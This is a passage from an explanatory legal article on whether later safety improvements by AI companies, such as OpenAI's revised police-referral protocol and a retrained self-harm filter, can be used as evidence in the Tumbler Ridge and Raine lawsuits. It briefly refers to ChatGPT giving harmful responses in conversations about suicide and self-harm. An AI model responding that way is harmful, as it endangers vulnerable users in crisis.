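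A duty to look would also need limits, because reviewing conversations intrudes on users' privacy and a mistaken referral can send police to the home of someone who is ill or writing fiction. OpenAI cited users' privacy when it explained its referral decisions to the Canadian government. Privacy is a good reason to review fewer conversations or set a higher threshold for contacting the police, but a weaker reason to ignore an account that employees have already read, since most of the intrusion has already happened.

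### Can a later improvement prove earlier negligence?

Companies often tighten their safeguards after a disaster, but American courts limit the use of these improvements as evidence that the old safeguards were inadequate. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of helping plaintiffs. Another is that careful companies also learn from accidents, so a repair doesn't prove earlier carelessness.

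A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. For example, if OpenAI argued that it could not have linked the Tumbler Ridge user's two accounts, the plaintiffs might be able to introduce evidence of a later system that successfully links such accounts. They would have a weaker case for introducing it if OpenAI accepted that linking the accounts was possible but argued that it had acted reasonably.

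The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. O'Leary's letter is dated 16 days after the shooting, but she wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol over "the past several months". At least some of the changes probably came before the attack, and the rule would not exclude those. The letter doesn't give a date for the more flexible criteria. If they were in force before 10 February, the plaintiffs could ask why OpenAI had not applied them to accounts it had recently banned. Rechecking those accounts would have given OpenAI a chance to refer this user without detecting anything new.

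It is less certain how a court would treat the statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The company could argue that the statement only describes an improved policy. The plaintiffs could argue that it is an assessment of the old evidence. Several federal appeals courts have admitted post-accident investigations because an analysis is not a repair. A similar dispute could arise over monitoring figures. If a company retests its old filter after an injury and finds a recall of 60 percent, the retraining that follows may be a protected improvement, but the 60 percent describes the filter that was running when the injury happened.

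California's own rule could lead to a different result in the Raine case, which is in state court. The state's evidence code bars using later precautions to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's highest court held that this bar doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines bring both kinds of claim. In October 2025, six months after Adam's death, OpenAI reported that an update had reduced bad responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent. His parents might be able to use that figure to argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed, though the judge could tell the jury to disregard it when considering negligence. They would first have to overcome the argument that product liability law doesn't apply to what a chatbot writes, which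 OpenAI and other AI companies have made in such cases, according to Claims Journal.

If OpenAI succeeds in moving the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to British Columbia, it might find it harder to keep its revised referral policy out of the trial. Canadian courts have generally been more willing than American ones to admit evidence of later improvements when it is relevant, though not as an admission of fault.
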